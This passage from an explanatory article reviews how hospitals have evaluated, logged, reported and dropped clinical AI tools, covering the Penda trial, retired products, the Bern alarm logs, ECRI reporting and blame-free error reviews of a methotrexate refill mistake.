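An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 AI outputs that came with red alerts, along with the clinicians' responses to them. Few hospitals collect such assessments. The panel rated 918 outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases.

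At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered sound, since only 82 outputs were neutral or unsafe. At least 521 of the unjustified decisions were failures to follow the advice fully, since clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases. By the panel's standard, these clinicians mainly relied on the AI too little. They had to read every red alert, but this did not ensure that they agreed with it.

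The panel may have been too hard on them. Experts who read the record afterwards don't know that the patient could not afford a test or had already refused it, unless someone wrote that down. Contextual judgement involves taking such facts into account. Partly following the advice may also have been sensible in some of the 573 cases.

Penda should not necessarily press clinicians to accept more suggestions. The trial used no extra incentives or enforcement, and stronger pressure would probably have led clinicians to accept more of the 42 bad suggestions as well as more of the 918 sound ones. If most of the sound suggestions corrected small omissions and a few of the bad ones were dangerous, that pressure might do more harm than good. The published counts don't measure how much harm each kind of mistake could have done.

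### Tools that hospitals dropped

American hospitals have reported more ordinary disappointments. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, November 2026) describes tools that chief information officers dropped because patients ignored them or because Epic had made them redundant. They include a virtual "navigator" at Baptist Health in Florida and cameras at Renown that used AI to guard against falls.

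Baptist's navigator was meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when something more suitable was available, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. Sha Edathumparampil, the executive responsible, concluded that AI "demands robust human oversight", repeated testing and a better fit with clinical work. Testing would have helped, because a few dozen sample cases would have shown that the tool sent nearly everyone to urgent or emergency care. It is less clear that oversight would have helped, because a nurse would have had to correct nine out of ten recommendations, and her corrections would not have made more patients use the tool.

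FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the health system had been told. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns and built its own. Mahaska Health in Iowa abandoned small, separate pilots of products that Epic, the health records company, seemed likely to duplicate. John Muir Health, also in California, kept pilots running despite poor adoption and disappointing results because the vendors were still improving their products.

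None of these executives describes clinicians following bad advice. It may seldom have happened, but a technology chief speaking to a trade magazine has little reason to mention it. The executives also might not know, because they see invoices, contracts and login counts more easily than a doctor accepting a wrong suggestion. Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana said of the add-on products his organisation was reconsidering, "These tools did not fail," in Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*. They brought small benefits that did not cover the cost of supporting and connecting them.

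Overselling has also continued. David Whitling, chief medical information officer at Boulder Community Health in Colorado, said early marketing had created unrealistic expectations about how much time AI would save clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say*. In 2011, Ferrucci had given IBM a similar warning about overpromising.

### Keeping a record of what the AI did

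A hospital may drop a useless tool because nobody logs in, but to find a harmful one it needs to know what the tool advised and what happened next. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record, MedLog, for every use of a model. It includes the model's version, the user, the patient, the inputs and outputs and, where possible, the outcome. Their co-authors include Karandeep Singh, who helped expose the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, and an Epic employee.

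An AI system at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Records from 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and that these early alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated. Doctors are usually at the bedside during that hour, so the hospital stopped notifying them of those alarms.

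The same records showed a second fault, which staff had not been able to see. The longer a patient went without a blood test, the lower the system rated the risk, even for patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours.

Hospitals don't learn about problems that are recorded only at another hospital. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI errors and near misses. Anyone in healthcare can report problems confidentially. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate, tell the person who made the report what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

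ECRI (2026) also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The sample is too small to provide a national rate, but the share who were unsure is notable because most respondents were responsible for safety.

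Voluntary reporting will not fill that gap on its own. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to federal figures cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026), and staff can report an AI error only if they realise AI was involved. Reports also don't show how often staff used a tool, and the same omission made the TruDi figures hard to interpret. A newer project could supply the missing counts. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the US Food and Drug Administration had hired it to analyse 12 months of performance data on AI devices from a group of hospitals and to publish the results. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

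### Reviewing a single error

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame and decide what to change. Mui, Sittig and colleagues propose the same for AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026). Staff who notice an error would save the AI's input and output, and a panel would then identify what triggered the error, how the AI or the workflow produced the risk, how it affected care, and what to do about it. Each correction would have a deadline and one named person responsible for it.

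The main example concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking it daily can be fatal. A 54-year-old woman arrives at a new practice with records that list methotrexate 10 mg but not how often she takes it. The label on her pill bottle says daily, and she asks for a refill. The doctor enters all this into a language model, which recommends refilling the prescription at 10 mg a day.

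The error arose from an incomplete record combined with a wrong label. The model relied on the label, missed a well-known danger, and made a recommendation that could have caused severe poisoning if the doctor had accepted it. Mui and colleagues suggest adding a fixed software rule to check how often the patient is to take methotrexate, verifying the prescription with its source, having a pharmacist review high-risk refills, and monitoring similar cases.

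The doctor in this case might think that the patient, the bottle and the AI independently agree, but the patient and the AI are both repeating the information on the bottle. Overlapping evidence misled radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment in the same way. A rule could block any daily prescription until someone confirms it, which would work even if the doctor made this mistake. Better instructions to the model might not work, because its instructions already told it to point out missing information and explain how that information would affect the recommendation, and it did neither.

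The case is a useful illustration, but the researchers invented it, along with four others, and gave all five to language models. Two reviewers then agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would be expected to understand their own categories the same way. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method in a working hospital. A proper test would measure whether hospitals that hold these reviews repeat fewer errors than those that don't.

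### Where the lessons agree and conflict

The changes differ greatly in how well anyone has tested them.

| Lesson | Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Promise less and attempt less (IBM insiders) | Watson became business software | A comparison on general language tasks, not medicine |
| Fit the model to each hospital (Epic) | Hospitals can train the sepsis model on their own data | The new version outperformed the original, but local training was only one of the changes |
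| Fit the advice into the visit (Penda and OpenAI) | Automatic checks with three levels of urgency | Randomised trial: better notes and plans, no significant change in treatment failure |
| Record every use (Noori and colleagues) | Bern withheld alarms in the first hour | Records justified the change, but fewer alarms is not proof of better care |
| Review errors without blame (Mui and colleagues) | A proposed procedure | Five invented cases |

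The most common lesson is that a tool has to suit the place where people use it. Google said so after its work in Thailand, and so did Epic's customers, Penda and most of the hospital executives. This lesson has the best evidence, although the evidence shows more clearly that clinicians worked better than that patients' health improved. It is also convenient for developers, because it shifts attention from the product to its surroundings.

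Hospitals disagree about how fast to adopt AI. Several executives responded to failed projects with more committees and stricter reviews. Another, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, thought his health system had "overindexed on caution" and should have gone faster where the use was clear. They may all be right about their own organisations, but neither side compared patients at cautious and fast-moving hospitals.

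Hospitals also disagree about whether to wait for Epic's AI tools. Buying fewer separate products saves money and leaves fewer connections between systems that can break. Yet TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* reports that 74% of health systems in an industry survey of just over 60 technology leaders said depending on their record vendor's AI plans was holding them back. In the same survey, 72% would have preferred a single AI partner. Epic's first sepsis model is a reason to be careful about relying on a record vendor, because hospitals got it as part of software they already had.

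The sharpest conflict is over who should notice when a tool goes wrong. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that he wants front-line staff to have their "spidey sense turned on all the time". Staff in Bern noticed the excess alarms, and a nurse in London caught an invented diagnosis. But the Bern staff could not tell when the tool had failed to raise an alarm, and the experiments with planted errors give little reason to expect constant vigilance from people who are busy with patients. Hospitals therefore need to keep their own counts of a tool's errors as well as collect staff complaints.

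Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, advises buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Hospitals do not find it easy to take devices offline. Sudipto Srivastava, who leads data and analytics at Montefiore in New York, said that healthcare organisations are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction".
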